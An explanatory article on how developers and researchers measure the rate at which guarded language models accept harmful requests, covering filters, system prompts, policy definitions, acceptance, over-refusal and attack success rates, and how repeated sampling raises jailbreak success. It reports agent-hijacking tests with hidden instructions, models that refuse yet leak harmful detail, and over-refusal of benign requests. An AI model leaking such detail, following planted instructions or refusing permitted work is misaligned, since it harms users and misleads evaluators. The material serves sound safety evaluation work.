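# Measuring how often guarded language models accept harmful requests and produce unsafe output

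## What is a guarded language model, and how is one tested for harmful output?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. To limit what the model will help with, developers train it to refuse certain requests, add standing instructions at the start of each conversation, and usually run separate filters over the user's messages and the model's replies. A guarded language model is the model and these safeguards, treated as one system.

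To test how well the guarding works, a tester sends the system a batch of requests, decides which replies are harmful and reports the result as a percentage. Developers publish these percentages with new models, and researchers use them to compare systems. To interpret a percentage, a reader has to know how the system processed each request and who decided what counted as harm.

### One request, layer by layer

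One example of a mild request is a local campaign volunteer asking a chatbot for an email that urges residents to vote for a new library tax. The volunteer plans to send the same text to everyone on the campaign's mailing list.

Before the model answers, the request goes through a guard, a separate classifier that sorts text into categories and flags some of them. The guard on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each on four levels from "safe" to "high", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The library email would presumably be rated safe on all four. Had the guard flagged it, the volunteer's software would have received an error instead of a reply. Amazon's service works similarly. When an input triggers a rule, the user receives a blocked message that the operator configured beforehand instead of an answer from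 the model, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

An input filter works best on requests that are obviously harmful. It cannot catch harm that first appears in the answer, because it checks only the request. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that people can get past prompt filters and that the filters can over-block benign use. For example, a worried parent's question about the signs of self-harm uses many of the same words as requests that a guard should block.

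A request that passes reaches the model together with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the operator writes and the user normally doesn't see. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses system prompts to give Claude instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). Another operator might tell the same model to discuss only cooking. How much an operator can change this way depends on the developer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wants its models to rank instructions by where they come from. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither operators nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. A system prompt is only more text, so a model may fail to follow it or may mistake other text in the conversation for instructions.

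Next the model responds to the request. During refusal training, the developer taught it to decline some requests and answer others, but it can also answer in part, for example by giving general safety information and leaving out the dangerous detail. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra refers to "safely completing unsafe requests", so a good response to a harmful request need not be a refusal. The model works from the whole conversation, which makes this layer more flexible than a list of categories. But OpenAI concedes in its account of the Model Spec that a model rarely knows a user's intent or what the user will do with the answer, and that training can never cover every situation that comes up in real use. The model in the example cannot tell whether the library email will go to ten neighbours or to ten thousand strangers.

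If the model writes the email, an output filter checks the text. This guard can catch an unsafe completion, meaning an output that breaks the rules, even when the request looked innocent. On Amazon's service, the operator can choose to replace a flagged reply with a stock message or mask only the sensitive information in it. An output filter tends to miss text that looks ordinary and does its harm later, such as a campaign email with invented endorsements. Many chatbots also show text while the model is still writing. In that case, Azure's filter stops the reply when it detects a problem, but the user may already have read the first part. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the operator's software has to check a data field for the error notice.

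Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, treat the input check and the output check as separate decisions, admission and release, because each controls something the other cannot. They add that leaving out a check is also a decision, since a system without an output check in effect releases everything.

So the volunteer may end up with a finished email, a polite refusal, an error, a stock message or half an email. The answer may also come from a different model. When something triggers the cybersecurity filters on Anthropic's model Fable 5, for example, Anthropic switches to Opus 4.8. The user then gets a normal answer that the model under test did not write, and the tester has to decide how to count it.

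Some guarding happens after a conversation ends. OpenAI lists offline detection and threat disruption as a separate layer, alongside trained refusals and live classifiers. A test that sends single requests and scores single replies does not evaluate that layer.

Developers stack safeguards in this way because none of them is good enough alone, a conclusion that *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) finds across recent safety research. But stacking also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose that three layers each miss a tenth of harmful requests, and that their misses are unrelated. Then only one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. But if each layer also wrongly stops 2 percent of harmless requests, nearly 6 percent of harmless requests are blocked. The one-in-a-thousand figure is probably too optimistic, since a strangely worded request may well be hard for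 all three layers to catch.

### Harmful according to which policy?

Whether the library email is a harmful request depends on the policy, the written rules that define which requests and outputs count as harmful. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibits political campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* specifies that the ban covers campaign emails, texts and posts that argue for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, and that it applies to all users, whether or not they work for a campaign. OpenAI does allow help with a speech that a person will deliver, so the volunteer may request a speech about the library tax but not a mass email with the same arguments.

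The election rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* are instead aimed at deception: fake personas, concealed sponsors, and false information about candidates or voting. An honest email from a real campaign breaks none of them. When Anthropic tests its models on election requests, it treats "creating campaign content" as legitimate. A system that writes the library email would therefore fail a test built on OpenAI's rules but pass one built on Anthropic's.

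Policies also change over time. Anthropic used to prohibit all campaign content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced that ban, from September 2025, with narrower rules against deceptive or disruptive uses and against voter targeting, after users complained that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The changelog beneath OpenAI's usage policies has fourteen entries since February 2021, though some record only small edits. Rates measured in 2024 and 2026 can therefore rest on different definitions of harm.

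One product can also be subject to several sets of rules. OpenAI's usage policies cover what people may do with its products, its Model Spec describes how the model should behave, and filters have their own categories. A campaign email, for example, breaks the usage policies but fits none of Microsoft's four filter categories. A tester who reports that a system "produced harmful output" therefore needs to name the document that defines the output as harmful.

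### The four parts of a test

Every test of a guarded language model has four parts: a set of requests, a system in a stated configuration, a judge, and a rule for turning the judge's verdicts into a rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put this into notation. A request P goes to a system L with settings φ, which produces the response R = L(P; φ). A judge J looks at the response and the request and returns J(R; P) = 1 if the response meets the criteria for undesirable behaviour, and 0 if it does not. For n requests, each tried once, the simplest rate is

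rate = [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] / n

or, in words, the share of requests that led to output the judge marked as unsafe. Precise definitions differ in what goes into the numerator and the denominator, and two rates with the same name may not count the same things.

The requests are a sample from a larger population, such as everything that malicious users might ask about elections. Anthropic's election test uses 600 requests, with 300 harmful ones paired with 300 legitimate ones. The legitimate requests matter because a system that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful half.

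The settings φ include the system prompt, the maximum length of a reply and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. For a guarded system, they must also include the filters and their settings. On its Foundry platform, Microsoft lets operators choose how severe content must be before a guard flags it, and whether the guard blocks flagged content or only labels it. If the model is part of an agent, a program that acts through software tools, a guard assigned to the agent completely overrides the guard assigned to the model. Two laboratories that report testing the same model may therefore have tested different systems. A system may also change while the operator's settings stay the same, because AWS, for example, automatically updates the models behind its guards.

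The judge can be a person, a fixed rule such as a search for certain phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that its verdict only stands in for that of an expert who applies the policy correctly. It is often a poor approximation. They also point out that a rate can be exact without measuring safety, as it would be if unsafe output were defined as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus".

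A judge is easy to confuse with a guard because the same classifier can do either job. A guard changes what the user receives while the system is running, and a judge scores the output afterwards. If a tester uses one classifier for both, at the same threshold, every output that reaches the judge has already passed the same check. The measured unsafe rate will then be about zero, whatever the system produces.

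The simple share above is only one possible scoring rule. A tester might instead try each request ten times and count it as a failure if any attempt produces harmful output, which can give a much higher figure for the same system.

### True and false positives

Guards and judges both sort items into two categories, and both get some wrong. The standard way to describe their mistakes starts with a table of counts. In the invented example below, a guard checks 1,000 requests, 100 of which are harmful under the policy in force.

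| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful under the policy | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| Harmless under the policy | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means flagged. The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, 45 out of 900, or 5 percent. Even at these rates, a third of the flagged requests (45 of 135) are harmless, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones nine to one. Which row a request belongs to depends on the policy. Letting the library email through is a false negative under OpenAI's usage policies and a true negative under Anthropic's.

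Most guards give a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator picks the threshold above which an item counts as flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Operators often choose a maximum false positive rate, say one harmless request in a hundred, and set the threshold to meet it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* points out that this works reliably only if the guard's scores match real frequencies, so that items with a score of 0.9 are harmful about nine times in ten. Developers sometimes accept extra false positives on purpose. For its model Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" in the cybersecurity filters and expected them to keep blocking some benign requests. Anthropic accordingly tells users in its usage policy that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

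### Who uses the rates

Developers use these rates primarily to decide whether a model is ready for release. The documents that accompany new models typically give figures for both kinds of failure. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, for example, covers harmless responses to harmful requests and refusals of benign ones. Researchers and customers use the rates to compare models or to find out whether a new safeguard has made a system safer. Operators who are about to switch on a new filter need to know what it would block. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect" mode in which the guard records what it finds but takes no action, so that the operator can check the flags before the filter affects users.

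Outsiders also have an interest in testing these models, since a developer's own figures are hard to take on trust. OpenAI says it publishes its Model Spec, which lists intended behaviours, partly so that anybody can check whether a model follows it. But OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires prior authorization from anyone who tries to bypass its guardrails, including by instructing a model to produce harmful output. Independent testers may therefore need the developer's permission to measure how often these models fail.

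## What exactly do the rates count?

A system can fail by helping with a harmful request, by writing something dangerous, or by turning away a person who asked for nothing wrong. Testers keep these failures apart with four rates, each of which is a fraction:

- acceptance rate = harmful requests that the system complies with ÷ all harmful requests in the test
- unsafe-completion rate = outputs that break the policy ÷ all outputs in a stated set
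- over-refusal rate = harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks ÷ all harmless requests in the test
- attack success rate = harmful goals for which the tester obtained unsafe output ÷ all harmful goals that the tester tried

Chouldechova and colleagues call the name "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, when the figures reflect a share of goals. A goal is what the tester wants to get out of the system, such as a leaflet with a false polling date. It remains the same goal however many times the tester asks for it and however the requests are worded.

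### One batch of 1,000 requests

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 requests, 200 of them harmful under the policy and 800 harmless. The harmful requests cover 50 goals, each worded four ways. A judge who makes no mistakes sorts the results as follows.

| What the user received | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that a filter blocked the exchange | 130 | 24 |
| A refusal with nothing harmful in it | 34 | 16 |
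| A refusal that still contains harmful detail | 6 | 0 |
| A safe answer | 12 | 754 |
| An unsafe answer | 18 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

The system complied with 30 of the 200 harmful requests (12 + 18), so its acceptance rate is 15 percent. It blocked or refused 40 of the 800 harmless ones, an over-refusal rate of 5 percent. Thirty outputs broke the policy (6 + 18 + 6), which is 3 percent of all 1,000 results. Harmful requests produced 24 of these. If those 24 cover 15 of the 50 goals, the attack success rate is 30 percent. The developer could therefore accurately report a failure rate of 3 percent while a critic reports 30 percent.

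The 3 percent also depends on which outputs the tester includes. Without the 154 blocked exchanges, in which the user saw only a notice, the rate is 30 out of 846, or 3.5 percent. Among harmful requests alone it is 24 out of 200, or 12 percent, and among the harmful requests that the system accepted it is 18 out of 30, or 60 percent. The overall rate also depends on the mix of requests. If half the batch had been harmful and the system had behaved the same way, about 6.4 percent of all results would have been unsafe. The acceptance and over-refusal rates would not have changed, since each uses only one kind of request.

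Real results can be just as ambiguous. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the attacker got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and for none of the others. The attack success rate is therefore 1 percent across all 200 questions, 2 percent for the dual-use ones and zero for the harmful ones.

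### Compliance without harm, and harm without compliance

In the invented batch, 12 harmful requests led to safe answers. This can happen when a model agrees to write a fake news story but produces something too vague to fool anyone. For another six requests, the model refused but gave harmful detail anyway. Anthropic saw this pattern in Fable 5.1, which in one test declined to name an injection dose and then gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. Six harmless requests led to unsafe answers, as when a student asks how past disinformation campaigns worked and gets a set of ready-made fake personas. A tester who checks only whether the model refused would miss the injection advice and the personas, and would count the useless news story as a failure.

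OpenAI used to train its models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to".

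Dual-use questions like these are a problem for the acceptance rate because the tester has to label each request as harmful or harmless before counting. If the tester had labeled the engineering version harmless, o3's detailed answer would have counted as a success. Yuan and colleagues use a separate dual-use category but note that their classifier tends to label some of these requests malicious.

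Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to train the model on the safety of what it writes. Each reply in training gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

A detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy gets no reward because s is 0, and a bare refusal, though safe, gets little because h is low. On a risky question, the model therefore gets the most reward by giving general information, or by refusing with reasons and alternatives. When asked the engineering version of the fireworks question, GPT-5 declined to give the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for vendors.

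One tester might call that reply a refusal because it opens with an apology, and another might call it partial compliance. A judge of outputs only has to decide whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal acts to focus on outputs, and it now tests whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. This rule allows a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, which a refusal-based test might have counted as a failure. The request still matters somewhat. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

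Anthropic and OpenAI now both use output-based measures for their main tests of harmful requests. Anthropic's "harmless response rate" is the share of harmful requests for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI previously called a similar measure "not_unsafe". *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the same shift in academic work on training, though its own method keeps the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers.

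Refusal counts are still in use. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59 percent. This is strong evidence that Astra accepts fewer such requests. But the figure doesn't show how many of the other 8.5 percent led to anything dangerous, or whether any of the refusals leaked harmful detail.

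### Partial help and degrees of harm

Testers who judge outputs still need a rule for partial answers. In its new test on influence operations, Anthropic grades partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful, even if the model doesn't complete the request. It also grades responses to single harmful requests strictly, so that reviewers see more kinds of failure. Many of the answers it flagged about illegal drugs discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A tester who counted only complete instructions as unsafe would presumably have reported a lower failure rate for the same answers.

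Harm can also come from several outputs that are each acceptable. Trajectory Labs, which tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards for Anthropic, reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allows each request on its own. In four of the sessions, the testers got a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, but only with the help of a second, weaker model. If Anthropic is right, those sessions contain no unsafe completions, but a tester who counts achieved goals would record four successes.

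Some testers replace the yes-or-no verdict with a scale. Yuan and colleagues had a model sort unsafe replies into four levels of harm, from negligible to high, based on the severity and likelihood of the worst outcome. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. Human reviewers, who rated replies about illegal behaviour on a four-point scale without seeing OpenAI's policy, also found GPT-5's unsafe replies less severe. If the top two ratings count as safe, 90 percent of GPT-5's replies were safe, compared with 85 percent of o3's. GPT-5's share of unsafe replies was therefore a third lower than o3's, and its share of replies with the worst rating was half of o3's.

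The number of failures and their severity can move in opposite directions. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways, so Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On malicious requests about illegal acts, the model with the new training did slightly worse on the yes-or-no measure. They suggest that the extra failures were probably mild.

Severity shares also need care, because they are calculated only over unsafe replies. For example, a model might produce ten unsafe replies, four of them severe. If a new version produces the same four severe replies and sixteen mild ones, the severe share drops from 40 to 20 percent, though the model is no safer. Counting severe replies per thousand requests avoids this problem. Yuan and colleagues include a severity breakdown over all replies in an appendix.

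Their helpfulness score, which runs from 1 to 4, has the same problem because they average it only over safe replies. This prevents a dangerous answer from getting credit for being useful. But if one model handles the difficult requests safely and another doesn't, the two averages cover different requests.

### The rate, layer by layer

For a system with filters on both sides of the model, the acceptance rate is the product of three shares:

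acceptance rate = (share of harmful requests that pass the input filter) × (share of those that the model complies with) × (share of those answers that pass the output filter)

In the invented batch, the input filter let through 80 of the 200 harmful requests, or 40 percent. The model complied with 40 of those 80, or 50 percent. The output filter then released 30 of the 40 answers, or 75 percent. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.50 by 0.75 gives 0.15, the acceptance rate given earlier.

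The formula works only if the tester measures each share on what the earlier layers let through. Suppose the tester had switched off the filters and sent the model all 200 harmful requests. The model might have complied with 48, the same 40 as before plus eight of the 120 that the input filter would have stopped. Its compliance rate would then be 24 percent instead of 50, because most of the 120 were blatant and the model refuses blatant requests. Using 24 percent in the formula gives a product of 7.2 percent, less than half the true rate.

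The product is too low here because the filter and the model tend to catch the same requests. It would be too high if a developer trained the filter specifically on requests that the model tends to accept, because the requests that got past the filter would then be easier than average for the model to refuse.

To get the rate of unsafe output instead, the tester has to count unsafe texts rather than compliant answers, because six of the batch's refusals leaked harmful detail. If all ten answers that the output filter stopped were unsafe, the model wrote unsafe text for 34 of the 80 requests that reached it, and 24 of those texts passed the filter. The rate of unsafe output is then 80/200 × 34/80 × 24/34, or 12 percent.

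Anthropic and OpenAI both run their main tests of harmful requests without the extra safeguards around the finished product. OpenAI does this to make sure the model's own behaviour is good enough, and notes that its jailbreak tests measure only one layer. A reader can't multiply these results by a filter's published miss rate to get the rate for the whole system.

A system prompt can change the result considerably. Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 5.33 percent of single harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 0.47 percent with the one from Claude.ai. Over-refusals rose from zero to 0.34 percent.

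Some guard layers can rewrite content as well as pass or block it. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) built guards for systems that plan a search, read web sources and write a report. The guards on the request, the plan and the report stop the process if the content is severely harmful, but rewrite content with milder problems and pass it on. The next stage works with text that differs from what the user or the model wrote, so a tester has to follow each request through the whole chain. Huang and colleagues report error rates for individual stages, and a defence success rate and an over-refusal rate for the whole system. They also switch on the guards one after another to measure what each adds to the ones before it.

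A filter may also send the request to another model. Anthropic says that Fable 5 sessions switch to Opus 4.8 in this way less than 5 percent of the time on average. If the invented system did the same and the second model answered all 24 harmless requests that the filter caught, the over-refusal rate would drop from 5 to 2 percent. But if the second model also complied with six of the 120 harmful requests that the input filter caught, and the output filter let those answers through, the acceptance rate would rise from 15 to 18 percent. A tester who wants to measure Fable 5 alone would leave out the second model's answers.

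*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how testers of Fable 5's abilities solved this problem in different ways. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, included the Opus answers in its scores. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with the Opus answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both figures also seems best for safety tests, since users experience the whole system but researchers may want to compare models.

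### What the rate is an estimate of

Everything so far concerns the particular requests in a test. People who quote a rate usually want to know something broader, such as how the system would respond to anyone who tries to deceive voters. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a tester should define this target quantity before choosing requests or a judge. Their definition has three components:

- a success criterion, s, which specifies exactly what counts as undesirable output for a given request, as an expert who applies the policy correctly would decide
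- a distribution of goals, D, which specifies what harmful things people ask for and how often each comes up
- conditions, C, such as what the tester knows about the system, what resources are available and which methods are allowed

The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. If each goal gets one attempt, the target quantity is

α = probability that s(L(P); P) = 1, when P is drawn at random from D

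As before, L(P) is the system's response to the request P. α is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request leads to output that really is undesirable. Testers can't observe α directly, so they replace s with a judge J and D with a finite list of requests, then estimate α as the share of those requests whose output J labels undesirable.

Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial to explain two requirements for comparing systems or attack methods. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the target quantities must be worth comparing. Suppose that 65 percent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40 percent on the standard one. The comparison makes sense only because both figures refer to the same kind of survival. If the new treatment's figure were for two years, even a very large trial couldn't show which treatment was better. The second requirement,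 measurement validity, is that each figure must actually measure its target quantity.

Even then, a higher survival rate doesn't show which treatment is better, because doctors also care about side effects and cost. For a chatbot, the obvious side effect is refusing harmless requests.

Coherence fails more easily in AI testing than in medicine. Some studies compare a method that gets one attempt per goal with a method that gets hundreds. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm also include two rates that count different things. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 99.3 percent of single requests. It behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60 percent of longer conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points. The second rate applies a stricter standard to a larger unit, so the gap of about 40 points doesn't mean the model gets that much worse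 as a conversation goes on.

Comparing risk areas is also difficult. If a system fails on more requests about crime than about adult content, the crime requests may have been harder to recognise as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. They consider such comparisons reasonable when both sets of requests reflect what real users ask, because the difference in failure rates then describes how the system behaves in ordinary use.

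A rate isn't valid if the requests or the judge don't match the definition of unsafe behavior. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten of which were about political activities. The study that introduced the set had reported success rates above 80 percent on these ten for two OpenAI models. But complying with only one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's rules. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. A high acceptance rate on such requests is poor evidence that a system is unsafe. Judges cause a similar problem if they make more mistakes on one system's outputs than on another's.

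Using the same test for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A developer may have unknowingly trained the newer system on the test requests, so that it scores better on them than it would on new requests. The tests also don't always have to be identical. To measure toxic speech in Canada, a tester needs one definition that covers both English and French, but different requests in each language.

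## How do repeated attempts change the rate?

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request and then comply when the user sends it again word for word. Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask fifty times, or thousands of times with a program. A rate based on one attempt per request doesn't show how often at least one of those attempts would succeed.

### From one attempt to many

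Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds, in the sense of producing unsafe output, with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

any-of-K rate = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.01, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60 percent with 90 attempts and 98 percent with 392. This increase comes from the additional attempts and doesn't mean the system has become less safe.

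The formula applies to one request. For a whole test set, the tester has to calculate the any-of-K rate for each request and then average the results, because using the average p would ignore how p varies between requests. Suppose two systems both have a one-shot rate (the success rate with one try per request) of 5 percent, so a test with one attempt per request can't distinguish them. In one system, every request has a 5 percent chance of succeeding on each try, so at least one of 50 tries succeeds for about 92 percent of requests. In the other, 5 percent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the rate after 50 tries is still 5 percent.

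Real systems fall in between. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a blog post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and checked whether it carried out five tasks its user had never asked for. The average success rate was 57 percent with one attempt and 80 percent with 25. If every attempt had had a 57 percent chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the agent presumably resisted some attacks nearly every time.

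### Comparisons with unequal attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two kinds of rate. It reported attack success rates for two methods of getting past the safeguards of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta: 0.89 for the newer method and 0.31 for the older one. But the newer method got 392 replies to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one, while the older method got a single reply. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per reply will almost always succeed at least once in 392 tries. The newer method may still be better, but these figures don't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the older method 392 tries as well, which would be easy because it already produces hundreds of versions of each request.

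They also tested repetition alone. They sent the smaller Llama 2 7B the same 160 supposedly harmful requests whose political items they had criticised, 50 times each, without changing a word. 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. The study that introduced the requests had reported 31 percent for a single try, 88 percent for the best of 17 specialised methods, and less than 60 percent for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests weren't really harmful, so the 83 percent is poor evidence that the model is unsafe. But it suggests that anyone who reports a new method's success over 50 tries should first show that it beats 50 plain repetitions.

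*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) repeated 50 plain requests 100 times each on the same model, at the default temperature of a popular program for running open models. None of the requests had succeeded with one try, but half succeeded within 100 tries, according to a language model that judged how specific and convincing each reply was. The figure was 100 percent with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, and about 42 percent in an informal check by hand. Some replies counted as successes were incoherent, and each extra reply is another chance for a judge to count a success wrongly.

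The number of attempts can even reverse the ranking of two methods. Nguyen and colleagues compared two on Vicuna, another open model. Method A got one reply per request and succeeded on 32 percent of requests, while method B got up to 25 replies and succeeded on 64 percent. When both could use up to five replies, method A succeeded on 66 percent and method B on 16 percent. This change also removed four of method B's five starting points, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the experiment only once. But Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar reversal on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini without changing either method, reported in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The method that did worse on a single try was ahead by the fifteenth.

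### Temperature and random seeds

Replies vary with the temperature and the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models at four temperatures, with five seeds per temperature. A language model then labeled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

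At temperature 0, 5 to 12 percent of requests changed label across the five seeds, even though a model at that setting always picks the most likely next word and should give the same reply each time. At temperature 1, 13 to 24 percent changed. Larsen attributes part of the variation at temperature 0 to tiny differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic. The judge also caused some of it by sometimes giving identical replies different labels. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable, perhaps because safety training sets clearer limits on self-harm. Whether larger models vary as much is an open question.

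Larsen concludes that single attempts are unreliable because, for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of all 20 only 92.5 percent of the time. This matters more for judging a particular request than for averaging over hundreds, where overstated risks for some requests partly offset understated risks for others. The majority label is also a poor guide to danger. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Its most common label is "refuse", but at that rate a user who asked five times would have a better than even chance of getting a full answer at least once.

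Temperature can also affect the any-of-K rate without changing the one-shot rate much. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 requests on Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of sampling settings, with 49 replies per request for each combination. The one-shot rate stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance of success where they had practically none. Over 49 tries, these small increases matter more than the decreases, because a request that goes from 0 to 2 percent gains a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while one that drops from 60 to 40 percent will still almost certainly succeed.

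### Predicting many attempts from a few

Sending every request thousands of times is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the any-of-K rate from fewer attempts. No prediction is necessary if the tester already has at least K replies per request. If n replies to a request include c unsafe ones, the best estimate is the chance that K replies drawn at random from the n include at least one of the c:

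any-of-K rate = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

Here C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K replies out of n. With one unsafe reply in 100 and K = 50, the estimate is 50 percent, because a random choice of 50 replies includes the unsafe one half the time. Putting p = 0.01 into the simpler formula gives only 39 percent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the longer formula for this reason, and shows in simulations that the simpler one is biased.

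Going beyond the number of replies collected is harder. A request that failed 100 times out of 100 has an observed success rate of zero, and a naive calculation would predict that it never succeeds. But its true rate might be one in 500, in which case it would probably succeed within 1,000 tries. Feng and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the values of p across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. One of its two parameters, α, describes how strongly the requests cluster near zero. The prediction for N attempts, based on n attempts per request, is then

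any-of-N rate ≈ 1 − (1 − any-of-n rate) × (n/N)^α

If α is 0.3, for example, every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share of requests that have never succeeded. A success rate of 60 percent after 100 attempts would rise to about 80 percent after 1,000 and 90 percent after 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tried this on 159 harmful requests with twelve combinations of method, model and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive calculation. Their largest error was about 6 points. However, half of the combinations ended above 97 percent, where a prediction can't be more than 3 points too high.

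An older approach plots the rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this could predict success rates above 100 percent. The points on the line all come from the same replies, so they aren't independent, and they may follow a straight line only when the number of attempts is very large. Kazdan and colleagues also use a beta distribution, and they make most of their attempts on the requests that have succeeded least often, because the result over 1,000 tries depends far more on whether a request succeeds once in 100 tries or once in 10,000 than on whether it succeeds 25 or 75 percent of the time.

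These predictions assume that attempts are independent and all have the same p. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions therefore don't cover anyone who learns from earlier refusals. A beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds, so it can't properly represent a request that the system will never answer. The fitted values apply only to the set of requests, method, system and judge used to obtain them.

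When a developer has millions of users, most of them send different requests. The chance that at least one of n requests leads to unsafe output is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which often depends mainly on the few requests with the highest p. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured p for each request in a small test set, fitted a line to the ten highest values (after a logarithmic transformation), and extended it to estimate the worst requests in a much larger set. Its forecasts of the risk from 90,000 requests for dangerous information, made using only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. This is accurate enough for an early warning but not for choosing between two similar models. The method also assumes that users send the same kinds of requests as the testers did.

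### Which figure suits which question?

The one-shot rate is the right figure for ordinary users, who ask once and accept the answer. Multiplying it by the number of harmful requests they make gives the expected number of unsafe replies.

The any-of-K rate suits a persistent adversary who keeps sending the same request. K should be a realistic number of tries for such a person, which may be small if the operator suspends accounts after repeated violations. Some requests succeed within a few tries. Larsen saw at least one compliant reply for about 13 percent of the combinations of request and model, and among these easier cases, the median expected number of tries to the first compliant reply was two.

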